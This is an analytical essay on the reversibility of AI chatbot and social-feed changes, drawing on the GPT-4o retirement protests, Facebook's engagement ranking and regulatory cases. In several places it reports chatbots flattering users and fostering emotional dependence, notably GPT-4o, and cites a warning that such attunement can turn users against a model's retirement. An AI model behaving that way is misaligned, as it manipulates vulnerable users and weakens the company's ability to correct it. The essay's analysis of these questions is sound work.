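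The study is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens. The researchers searched for terms related to attachment and overuse, and told the language model that extracted the quotations to prioritise dependence and distress, so teenagers who were content had little chance of appearing. The model that screened the posts was right about 91% of the time in a test on 1,000 of them, but it inferred age from clues such as mentions of exams and parents, and nobody verified the writers' ages. The posts also come from 3,523 accounts, so they do not follow many individuals from first attachment to later dependence.

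If Namvarpour and colleagues are right, dependent users who can't take a companion elsewhere suffer more when the company changes it, but they can also less credibly threaten to leave, because leaving would mean losing the companion altogether. The company may therefore face less pressure to avoid or reverse the changes that hurt users most.

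## Why users can resist both a rollback and a replacement

People get attached to whichever model they have been using. If a company replaces it, some of them want it back. If the company then keeps the new model for months, other people get attached to that one, and restoring the old model would disappoint them.

Users were divided within a week of GPT-5's launch. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath that some people loved GPT-4o while others felt strongly that GPT-5 was better. By November 2026, GPT-5.6 had devoted users too, though it came from the model line that GPT-4o's defenders had rejected. One user quoted by Blake called GPT-5.6 the last great writing model, and another planned to cancel a Pro subscription over its retirement.

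### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and the share of them attached to its model after t days is

share attached = 1% × (1 − e^(−t/180))

The share of attached users rises fastest at the start and levels off at 1%, or 10,000 people. After 3 days, about 165 people are attached, so withdrawing a bad update at that point disappoints hardly anyone. After 450 days, roughly as long as GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default, the number is about 9,180.

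The company then replaces the model and runs the successor for 180 days. By then, about 6,320 people are attached to the successor. If half of those attached to the old model still want it, keeping the successor disappoints 4,590 people, while restoring the old model disappoints about 6,320.

The timing matters a great deal. The table assumes that the number of people who want the old model back halves every 180 days.

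| Days since the replacement | Disappointed if the company keeps the new model | Disappointed if it goes back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,070 | 165 |
| 30 | 8,180 | 1,540 |
| 90 | 6,490 | 3,930 |
| 180 | 4,590 | 6,320 |
| 360 | 2,290 | 8,650 |

In the first weeks, a rollback disappoints far fewer users than keeping the replacement. The numbers are equal after about 139 days, and from then on a rollback disappoints more. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within five days, when giving in to users looks most attractive by this estimate.

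The 1% ceiling may be too high. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That figure covers attachment to ChatGPT rather than to a particular model, but using it as the ceiling lowers the 180-day numbers to about 690 and 950 per million. For a product with 800 million users, that is still roughly 550,000 and 760,000 people.

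The speed of attachment matters more for quick rollbacks. If the 180 in the formula were 7, about 3,490 people would be attached after three days, and even a fast rollback would disappoint them. If it were 720, only about 40 would be attached after three days. In that case, after 180 days, keeping the new model would disappoint 2,320 people and going back would disappoint 2,210.

The relative size of the two groups is much less certain. If only a tenth of the old model's attached users still wanted it after 180 days, keeping the successor would disappoint 920 people rather than 4,590. The example also assumes that people can be attached to both models. If instead the 4,590 people who still wanted the old model never became attached to the successor, and only 10,000 people could become attached to either model, at most about 3,420 would be attached to the successor. Bringing back the old model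 would then disappoint fewer people than keeping the successor.

So the date when the numbers cross means very little. Going back still gets harder over time in all these variations, but mainly because the formula assumes that attachment grows with use. There is little evidence for that assumption. Few people objected when OpenAI withdrew its April update after about four days, and many did when it removed GPT-4o after 451 days, but the two changes also differed in other ways.

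No company seems to have tested the cases in the bottom rows of the table by making everyone return to an old model after months on a new one. Luka restored the old Replika only for people who had used it, and OpenAI put GPT-4o in a menu beside GPT-5. Both companies avoided taking the new version away from anyone who liked it, but they had to keep two versions running.

### Status quo bias and loss aversion

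A single user can also oppose switching models in either direction, without being deeply attached to either one. This can happen because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Suppose a user feels losses twice as strongly as gains. Model A tells better jokes, worth 10 points to this user, and model B gives more accurate answers, worth 15. Moving from A to B feels like a gain of 15 and a loss of 20, or −5 overall. Moving from B to A feels like a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, or −20 overall. The user would be better off with B but dislikes both moves.

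Status quo bias is a preference for the current arrangement because it is the current one. It can help a company that has just replaced a model, since people who never open the model menu accept the new default. Most ChatGPT users seem to have done this in August 2025. Once they are used to the new model, the same bias makes them reluctant to go back to the old one.

Neither Lai nor Wu tested for these biases among #keep4o protesters, and the biases are hard to distinguish in the protesters' posts from attachment or from reactance, the urge to resist losing a choice. A company could find out more by randomly giving new users one of two models and offering everyone a swap a month later. If most people in both groups kept the model they had, familiarity would explain their choices better than quality. Repeating the test with swaps offered after a week and after a year would show how quickly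 preferences harden, which had to be assumed in the worked example.

### A delay is not irreversibility

One could object that none of this makes a model change irreversible. OpenAI retired GPT-4o 190 days after its first attempt. In the worked example, the number of people who want the old model back keeps falling, so a company that waits can finish the replacement with less resistance. OpenAI waited until only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, which fits this pattern.

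I think the objection is right about replacements like this one, where the company already has a better model and only has to wait for demand to fall. It is weaker for faults that take a long time to find. If a company discovers after 360 days that its new model is slowly making people more isolated, about 8,650 people in the example are already attached to it. Going back to the old model would disappoint them, but so might moving to a third. Waiting doesn't help either if everyone keeps using the faulty model, because the number of people attached to it keeps growing.

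A delay can also cause harm that no later retirement undoes, if the model is dangerous for some of the people who keep it.

Some demands would make a change irreversible if the company gave in to them. On 7 October 2026, a #keep4o campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it has retired, as 量子位 reported. BlueBeba wanted only the finished model, not the training data or methods, and compared this to asking for a dish without its recipe. If OpenAI agreed, it would not have to pay to keep serving GPT-4o, but it could never withdraw the model again or send users' sensitive conversations to a safer one. OpenAI has so far refused to release the weights, which is partly why the protest has caused only a delay.

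### Leaving and complaining

Disappointed users do a company little harm until they act. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to an unsatisfactory organisation. People can leave (exit), or they can say what is wrong and try to change it (voice).

Lowenstein (2025) uses an overcooked hamburger to explain the difference between complaining ("voice") and leaving ("exit"). A diner who complains sends a clear message, although the waitress may ignore it. A diner who never comes back sends a more forceful message, but the restaurant can't tell whether the hamburger was the reason. People can complain first and leave later, but once they leave they lose the chance to complain. When leaving is easy, as with a brand of detergent, complaining is hardly worth the effort. Tufts University's short summary of *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* notes that voice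 is often the more difficult and stressful option.

Lai uses this distinction to explain why GPT-4o's users protested so hard. Many relied on ChatGPT for work or study, which made leaving impractical. Those who thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o on OpenAI's platform also could not imagine taking it elsewhere, so protest was the only response left. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship" and considers it a risk whenever a company ties a companion's identity closely to its own technology.

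Wu similarly infers from the small number of posts about alternatives that users doubted anything could replace the model, and were not wondering how to switch.

But exit was still possible for some users, even among the protesters. In one post in Lai's collection, a user wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini, Google's chatbot. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that several people in an August 2025 discussion with Altman announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Announcing a cancellation combines exit with voice, because the company loses a customer and learns why.

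Between August and February, cancelling a subscription meant giving up GPT-4o, so the people most attached to it had the strongest reason to keep paying. That reason disappeared once OpenAI withdrew the model. "No 4o — no subscription for me," wrote one Reddit user quoted in Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model*. Users' threats to leave are therefore most credible just after a company removes a model, when restoring it is also easiest.

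### How a small group can move a company

Heath asked Turley why OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back if the backlash wasn't hurting usage. Turley agreed that usage and growth looked good, but said a product should serve both average users and the most demanding ones. Most people would see a simple product, while a "vocal minority" could turn on the full list of models in their settings. Turley also thought OpenAI might not be able to tell from usage data how heavy users felt, so it had to pay attention to where those users talked.

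On this account, OpenAI listened to a minority without being forced to. A company would prefer to describe giving way like this, but there was no obvious mass departure at the time. The figures could hardly have shown one, because Turley was describing only four days of data and people who cancel a monthly subscription usually keep access until the month ends.

A minority can still matter a lot to revenue. In the worked example, 4,590 people want the old model after 180 days, which is less than 0.5% of users. If 5% of the million users subscribe and all 4,590 are among them, they make up about 9% of subscribers. Probably not all of them would subscribe, but people who use a chatbot every day are more likely than others to pay for it.

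Giving way was also fairly easy. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers. Turley told Heath that the company had always meant to keep old models on the $200 Pro plan, but had underestimated how many heavy users were on cheaper plans. Restoring GPT-4o to those users extended an exception that OpenAI already wanted to make.

The protesters also drew a lot of attention. Posts by the 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection had 58.4 million views, more than 9,000 per account, although many of those views may have come from the same supporters. In China, where people need a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT, some users wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI still kept to its February retirement date, so publicity alone was not enough to save the model.

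There is little sign that sympathy among OpenAI's staff helped users resist. Turley admitted he was surprised by how strongly people felt about one model. But Wu notes that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. A developer later posted a joking invitation to the model's "funeral", according to TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life*. Some employees had reasons to sympathise with people ChatGPT might have harmed. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users, colleagues came forward to describe what relatives or friends had been through, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

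People who use a chatbot less may influence a company more than those who protest. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told OpenAI employees that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and the company moved to let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Turley also cited severe competition, so the memo does not show that users missed GPT-4o. But the goal put pressure on OpenAI to change the default model that everyone used, while the August protest had only won some people access to an old one.

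### What pushes the other way

Running an old model takes computing power that a company could use for newer ones. Turley told Heath that old models cost something to serve, some more than others, but that OpenAI would like to keep GPT-4o unless it had a major reason to retire the model.

By early 2026, OpenAI had at least one reason to retire GPT-4o. According to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because its potential for harm was difficult to contain. The public announcement had not given this reason. Lawsuits over users' deaths also made that harm a financial risk.

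The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. But GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would appear in most such cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. A fair comparison would need the number of cases per user for each model.

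To Vima attributes both GPT-4o's popularity and its potential for harm to its tendency to form emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging people. If that is right, a company may get evidence that people love a model at the same time as evidence that it harms some of them. The company then has to weigh the two, and the people who love the model are likely to far outnumber those it harms.

### When the protesters are right

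Resistance can also correct a company's mistake, as complaints about OpenAI's flattering update did in April 2025. If OpenAI had gone only by how often its test users came back, it would have kept the update. Complaints were a better signal here than departures because people who enjoy flattery in the moment may keep using a product that they would criticise if asked.

Some of the August complaints were accurate too. Just after GPT-5's launch-day routing failure, one English-speaking user in Naito's collection wrote that the model struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Such complaints help a company find faults that it would miss if it treated all resistance as irrational attachment.

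Many protesters also had complaints about OpenAI's behavior that were reasonable even if GPT-5 is the better model. The most common theme in Wu's collection, at 15.3% of the posts clear enough to interpret, was how the company responded to users and whether they could trust it.

When users force a company to reconsider a model change, they exercise some of the control over AI that some people worry humans will lose. Making chatbots easy to change would be no great achievement if it only let companies ignore their users.

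The model may have influenced what its users want. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement. In that case, users defend the model partly because of its fault. But people are often loyal to good teachers and doctors too, so the strength of users' attachment cannot show whether the model has manipulated them or helped them.

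A complaint that a new model contradicts itself is much easier to judge than a claim about a model's effect on someone's life, because anyone can test for contradictions, and the company can fix them and see whether the objections stop. One user quoted in Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* credited GPT-4o with a renewed will to live, while several families blame it for a death. Each could be right about the person they describe. To decide whether the protesters were right to oppose the shutdown, OpenAI would need to know how people fared both while using the model and after losing it.

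## Recommender feeds put to the same tests

User attachment makes changes to a chatbot harder to reverse, but changes to a feed could be harder still. Feeds easily pass the test of technical reversibility, since a company that has kept its old ranking weights can use them again. It is less clear whether companies are willing to do that, and whether the people a feed affects then return to their earlier behavior. The best-documented case is a change Facebook made in 2018.

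### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos. Research suggested that passive use was bad for people, and Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz describe a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation of the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and Facebook feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

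Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, in points, and organised the News Feed to produce as many as possible.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The company then adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

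One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people supposedly say, received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. Many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, but angry comments earned as many points as kind ones. If every comment counted as significant and none of the shares included text, the post earned 480,000 points from comments and 65,000 from shares, the equivalent of 545,000 likes.

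In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, junk science and gross images, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to produce bad material. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. Traffic had fallen by 46% at Breitbart and by 53% at Topix, a site known for its local forums.

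But Facebook's own researchers were hearing much the same from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

These are the parties' own explanations, and a party that has become nasty has a motive to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this is weak evidence about the effect because the 15 months it covers began in late 2017, before Facebook changed the formula. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, and the points would create that incentive.

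### Three years to a wider fix

Facebook learned of the problem early, when many users said in surveys during the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had fallen. In April 2019 a data scientist at the company proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The company's data scientists later focused on part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it.

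In the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced this effect for civic and health posts, after doing so had limited the spread of false content in early tests. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other posts. According to her memo of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it meant a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

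Facebook had the technical means to make the change sooner but was not yet willing. It had already made the change for two kinds of post, and was making similar ones in countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a later Journal report that in 2021 Facebook stopped giving predicted comments and shares any weight in promoting civic posts.

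Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom have worked at platforms, distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric: as a company-wide goal, as a team's goal for the next 6 to 12 months, as a condition for launching a feature, and as a weight in the ranking formula. Facebook used MSI both to rank posts and to decide what to launch. Any fix that succeeded in discouraging angry comments and reshares was therefore likely to lower MSI and fail Zuckerberg's condition.

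Short experiments make such fixes look worse for engagement than they are. Platforms typically run launch experiments for a week or two. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test in which some users' feeds had fewer of the adjustments that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months. Neither test involved MSI, but together they suggest that a company may reject a correction because of a temporary drop in engagement.

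Facebook would also have lost some benefits by fully restoring the 2017 formula. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it kept its March 2025 update despite its flattery because it was better at maths and coding.

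### What the formula had changed outside Facebook

Restoring the old weights in 2020 would not have restored the old feed, because the posts being ranked would have come from people who had spent two years learning which posts the new ranking favored. A chatbot snapshot has less of this problem, because the model gives much the same replies to the same prompts regardless of how other people have been using it.

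Experiments on feeds tend to miss this effect. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* discusses earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking for individual users and found no significant effect on polarization within three months. Such experiments cannot show what happens when a ranking changes what everyone posts, because the participants still see posts written for the normal feed.

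Some effects of Facebook's 2018 change were permanent. Publishers Clearing House bought Topix in 2019. More than a dozen publishing executives told the Journal that the change, after years of shifting policies, convinced them they could not rely on Facebook for traffic. A better formula in 2021 would not necessarily have changed their minds.

But publishers and parties that adapted to the feed did not necessarily want to keep it. Peretti was asking Facebook to undo the incentive that BuzzFeed had adapted to, and many parties, including some that had become more negative, worried about the long-term effects on democracy. Hagey and Horwitz describe no publisher or party that lobbied to keep the extra points for comments and reshares. Many of GPT-4o's defenders, by contrast, loved the model they had adapted to.

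YouTube's history also suggests that creators who have adapted to a platform's ranking cannot easily stop the platform from changing it. Until about 2012, YouTube's recommendations relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. YouTube then gave much more weight to watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, note that a concern for quality can explain the change, but so can advertising revenue, since longer sessions contain more adverts. Either way, YouTube abandoned a formula that many creators had learned to exploit.

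So the outside world's adaptation to Facebook's formula mainly hindered a full reversal. In practice, the formula was hard to reverse because Facebook was reluctant to lose engagement.

### Instagram's retreat in July 2022

Instagram, which belongs to the same company as Facebook, backed down much faster. In the summer of 2022 it was testing a version of the app that opened to full-screen photos and videos, and it was showing people more recommended posts from accounts they did not follow. On 25 July Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared a meme asking the company to "Make Instagram Instagram again". Other celebrities and users joined in (Hearing, 2022, *Instagram admits it has been feeding us too many mediocre videos*). One popular streamer complained of having two TikTok apps.

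On Tuesday Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the changes in a video. By Wednesday he had told the journalist Casey Newton, in an interview for Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*, that Instagram would end the full-screen test over the next one to two weeks and temporarily show fewer recommended posts. He would not say how many fewer.

Celebrities probably weren't the only reason Instagram retreated. Mosseri said people were frustrated with the full-screen design and "the usage data isn't great". Facebook had kept its original News Feed despite protests because users were spending much more time on the site, whereas Instagram's new design was doing badly by the company's own measures. Mosseri may have preferred to credit the data because giving in to a meme is embarrassing. But the design was also easy to withdraw, since only a small percentage of users had it and few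 people could have got used to it.

Mosseri expected the number of recommendations to grow again once Instagram had improved them. That same Wednesday, Zuckerberg said the company, now called Meta, planned to roughly double their share by the end of 2023. It later gave these figures.

| Date | Recommended share on Facebook | Recommended share on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | About 15% of what people saw in the feed | Higher than on Facebook |
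| April 2023 | Over 20% of what people saw in the feed | Over 20% in the feed, about 40% across the app |
| April 2024 | About 30% of posts in the feed | Over 50% of what people saw |

The 2023 figures come from FOX 35 Orlando's *People spent 24% more time on Instagram after launch of AI-powered Reels*, and Meta (2024) gave the 2024 figures on an earnings call. Meta did not always measure the same thing. The 40% figure covers all of Instagram, including areas outside the main feed where people go to watch strangers' videos. Without an exact Instagram figure for July 2022, outsiders cannot work out how far recommendations fell or how soon they recovered.

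Within two years of Instagram's retreat, most of what people saw on the app came from recommendations. The protest ended a test of a new design but only briefly interrupted the change that the Kardashians' meme was about. The concession on GPT-4o was also temporary, though OpenAI's subscribers kept the old model for six months, while Instagram's users could not choose to keep the old mix of posts.

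### Attachment to a feed

Mosseri thought the protest combined four complaints. Some people disliked the full-screen design, some preferred photos to video, and some did not want posts from strangers. Others were upset that their own posts were reaching fewer people, and blamed whichever change they had just noticed. As with "bring back 4o", people who wanted different things used the same slogan.

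Creators' dependency on reach is instrumental, because they earn money from their audiences. Newton called it "a bit rich" for the Jenner and Kardashian family to present themselves as mainly concerned with friends when so much of their business depended on Instagram. Mosseri agreed that creators need stability and some predictability in their income, but he also wanted to help new creators find an audience. These aims conflict because, for a given amount of scrolling, reach that a ranking change takes from one creator goes to another. Creators are therefore unlikely to resist such a change as a group.

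Feed users show less sign of relational attachment. A person may love the people whose photos appear in a feed without caring how those photos are ranked, and can still find those people elsewhere if the ranking changes. Mosseri said that friends were already sharing more photos through private messages and temporary "stories" than in the feed. Newton and Hearing quote many annoyed users, but none who mourned a ranking formula the way #keep4o users mourned GPT-4o.

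Users do respond when a company takes the algorithm away. Cunningham and colleagues collected results from experiments that gave people chronological or nearly chronological feeds:

- In a Facebook experiment described in a 2018 document, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling.
- In 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over about three months.
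- Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

This could mean that people valued the algorithm's choices, or that they had found it hard to stop scrolling. Satisfaction is a better test of whether they missed the algorithm. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers assigned Twitter users to algorithmic and chronological timelines. People liked, commented on and retweeted more posts with the algorithmic timeline, but their average satisfaction was 3.21, compared with 3.23 for the chronological one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

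The same people were somewhat more satisfied, at 3.38, during a stage when the researchers left their timelines alone. They may have disliked losing the choice, preferred what they were used to, or grown tired of the study. The difference is small and does not suggest that people were particularly attached to the algorithm.

Cunningham and colleagues report that users often make little use of ranking controls, although those who do use them tend to choose better posts. Most people seem to accept the feed they get and vary how often they use it.

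That makes their resistance hard to see. In Hirschman's terms, GPT-4o's users relied on voice, while people with a less absorbing feed make a partial exit by opening the app less. The company sees the fall in use in its own data, so users don't need to start a hashtag campaign to bring the old algorithm back. A feed's users can therefore make a correction expensive without feeling strongly about it.

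The earlier, chronological kind of feed has faults too. When Facebook and Instagram assigned people to one in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal ranking used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological feed lost some of the benefit of those quality measures. A platform that wanted to undo its engagement ranking would have to keep or rebuild these later corrections.

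### Courts and regulators

Governments have begun to demand changes that companies would not make themselves. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling their users. Gamba and colleagues report that early audits found limited implementation of this rule. Meta offered a chronological feed, but the option was hard to find, and closing the app restored the profiled feed.

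In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that the group later sued Meta in Amsterdam. Ahead of a national election, it argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why. On 2 October the court gave Meta two weeks to make the chronological feed option easy to find and the user's choice permanent, with a penalty of €100,000 per day of delay, up to €5 million.

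*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta replied that this would require radical changes and take at least six to twelve months. Meta made the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Another 4% had to wait until at least mid-March while Meta fixed bugs. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal acknowledged that the two-week deadline had been unrealistic, but doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because the old limit was too weak an incentive. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old €5 million limit in 50 days.

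A company's estimate of how long a change will take can evidently depend on whether it wants to make the change. The fix still came almost ten weeks after the 29 October election that had made the case urgent. The fix may not last, because Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and, as Fabbri notes, could go back to the version it uses elsewhere in the EU if it wins.

The Dutch order also did not change the ranking itself. People who choose a different feed can now keep it, but Fabbri asks whether people will choose one, and the low use of other controls suggests that most won't. OpenAI likewise did not change the default when it restored GPT-4o.

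On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA by leading people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about subjects such as weight loss or sadness. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users say they want, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Officials believed this was the world's first enforcement action against a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

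TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission decides. The Commission opened its investigation more than two years ago. It had already objected to TikTok's infinite scrolling in February. At the time, a legal researcher told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that appeals in earlier cases had taken a year or more. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, which Meta disputes (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). None of these findings has yet forced a platform to change its ranking.

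American courts have been more cautious about algorithms. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, verify ages more strictly and limit teenagers' hours. But the judge refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to CNA's *How could New Mexico's $567 million ruling change Meta?*. Meta had argued that some of the state's demands were technologically impossible.

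Later that month a federal judge approved Meta's settlement with 29 other states. Among many other things, it offers teenagers a chronological feed of posts from people they are connected with, but this too is opt-in, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026).

Companies can also claim a right to rank posts as they like. In a lawsuit against California, Meta (2025) argues that the state's limits on personalised feeds for teenagers violate the First Amendment, because choosing and arranging other people's posts is a form of expression. If courts agree, American governments will find it harder to force a platform to change its feed, but the platform will be as free as before to change it voluntarily.

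### Chatbots and feeds case by case

The table compares three chatbot changes with three feed changes. Times run from the first known complaints to the date the company reversed the change or began reversing it.

| Change | Time to reversal | Who wanted it | Who resisted it | Did the earlier state return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattering update, 2025 | Less than a week | Users, publicly | A few users, on a forum | Nearly, with a different system prompt |
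| GPT-4o's removal, 2025 | Five days | Users, publicly | Nobody for long | For subscribers, for six months |
| Replika's loss of erotic roleplay, 2023 | Seven weeks | Users, publicly | Luka, under pressure from a regulator | For people who had joined before February 2023 |
| Facebook's MSI ranking, 2018 | Nearly two years for civic and health posts, three for wider tests | Staff and publishers, mostly in private | Zuckerberg, in private | Only in part |
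| Instagram's redesign and extra recommendations, 2022 | About a week | Users and celebrities, publicly | Mosseri, publicly, for a day or two | The test ended, but recommendations soon grew again |
| Meta's disappearing feed choice, 2025 | Nine months | Campaigners, in court | Meta, in court | Not applicable: Dutch users got a lasting choice |

Much of the chatbots' apparent lead in speed comes from comparing a one-week episode at OpenAI with a three-year one at Facebook. The flattering update and Instagram's full-screen test were both new, conspicuous and unpopular, and both companies backed down within days. Facebook's ranking is more comparable to the slower harm associated with GPT-4o. OpenAI took five months after the first worrying emails to introduce a less flattering default model, and another six to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Facebook was still slower, but by a factor of perhaps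 three or four.

The kind of resistance differed more consistently. GPT-4o's users campaigned in public, while at Facebook the decisive objection came from the chief executive in a meeting. Outsiders know about that objection only because the Journal obtained the memo. Public campaigns are easier to notice, so counting protests would make chatbots look harder to correct than feeds, even if private objections had delayed corrections to feeds for longer.

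The companies also treated engagement differently. Meta retreated quickly on Instagram, where usage data supported the complaints, and slowly on Facebook, where it did not. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update even though test users were more likely to come back to it. One reason may be that Facebook earned nearly all its money from advertising, so it lost revenue when people scrolled less, while a ChatGPT subscriber pays the same however often they use it. But two decisions by Meta and one by OpenAI are too few to establish this explanation, and OpenAI later set its own target for daily users.

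All three feed cases come from Meta and two of the three chatbot cases come from OpenAI, so the table may reflect differences between the two companies as much as differences between feeds and chatbots. Facebook also made its decisions between 2018 and 2021, when it had less reason to fear regulators than OpenAI had in 2025.

These cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Public outrage makes a change famous and probably gets it reversed sooner, so the quick cases may be quicker than usual. Facebook's ranking, by contrast, became famous as an example of a company that knew about a problem and did little. For both chatbots and feeds, the sample omits quiet reversals, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini snapshot in June 2025 and the many ranking experiments that platforms end after a week or two. To compare chatbots and feeds properly, researchers would need a complete list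 of the changes that several companies made over the same period, including those that outsiders didn't notice.

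## Ways to change a model that people are attached to

A company that wants to change a popular model can warn its users, let them keep the old one for a while, or make the new one feel more familiar. These measures work best when the old model is merely out of date, but if it is harming people, some of the measures prolong the harm.

### Advance notice

Notice gives people time to save their conversations, try other models and, as Soulmate's users did, say goodbye. Developers tend to get more notice than people who use the app. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised versions, though previews may get only two weeks. It gave ChatGPT users between 15 and 90 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 from the app.

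OpenAI does not always seem to meet its own minimum. Developers using GPT-5 got six months' notice, but on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that the last two dated snapshots of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later.

Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and the five notices it gave developers in 2026 ranged from 60 to 62 days. People who use the Claude app can lose a model much earlier than developers do. Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from the app's menu on 16 January 2026, according to its *Release notes*, but developers kept Opus 4 until June and Opus 4.1 until August. Developers' longer access helps people with an instrumental dependency on a model more than people with a relational attachment, who are more likely to talk to it in the app.

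There is little evidence about how far advance notice eases the loss, beyond the loose comparison between Soulmate and Replika. Notice doesn't prevent protest. GPT-4o's second removal was announced in advance and drew more posts than the first, perhaps partly because campaigners had a date to organise around.

Giving advance notice is also a bad idea when a model has a dangerous fault. If OpenAI had given 60 days' notice before withdrawing its flattering update, people would have used it for over two months instead of about four days. OpenAI's policy for developers therefore allows faster retirement when safety or compliance requires it.

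Sometimes a company has no choice about withdrawing a model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later and restored it on 1 July. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, the US government had the model pulled. A company also can't warn people about a change it doesn't know it has made. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its "Extended" setting, and did not restore it until 4 February.

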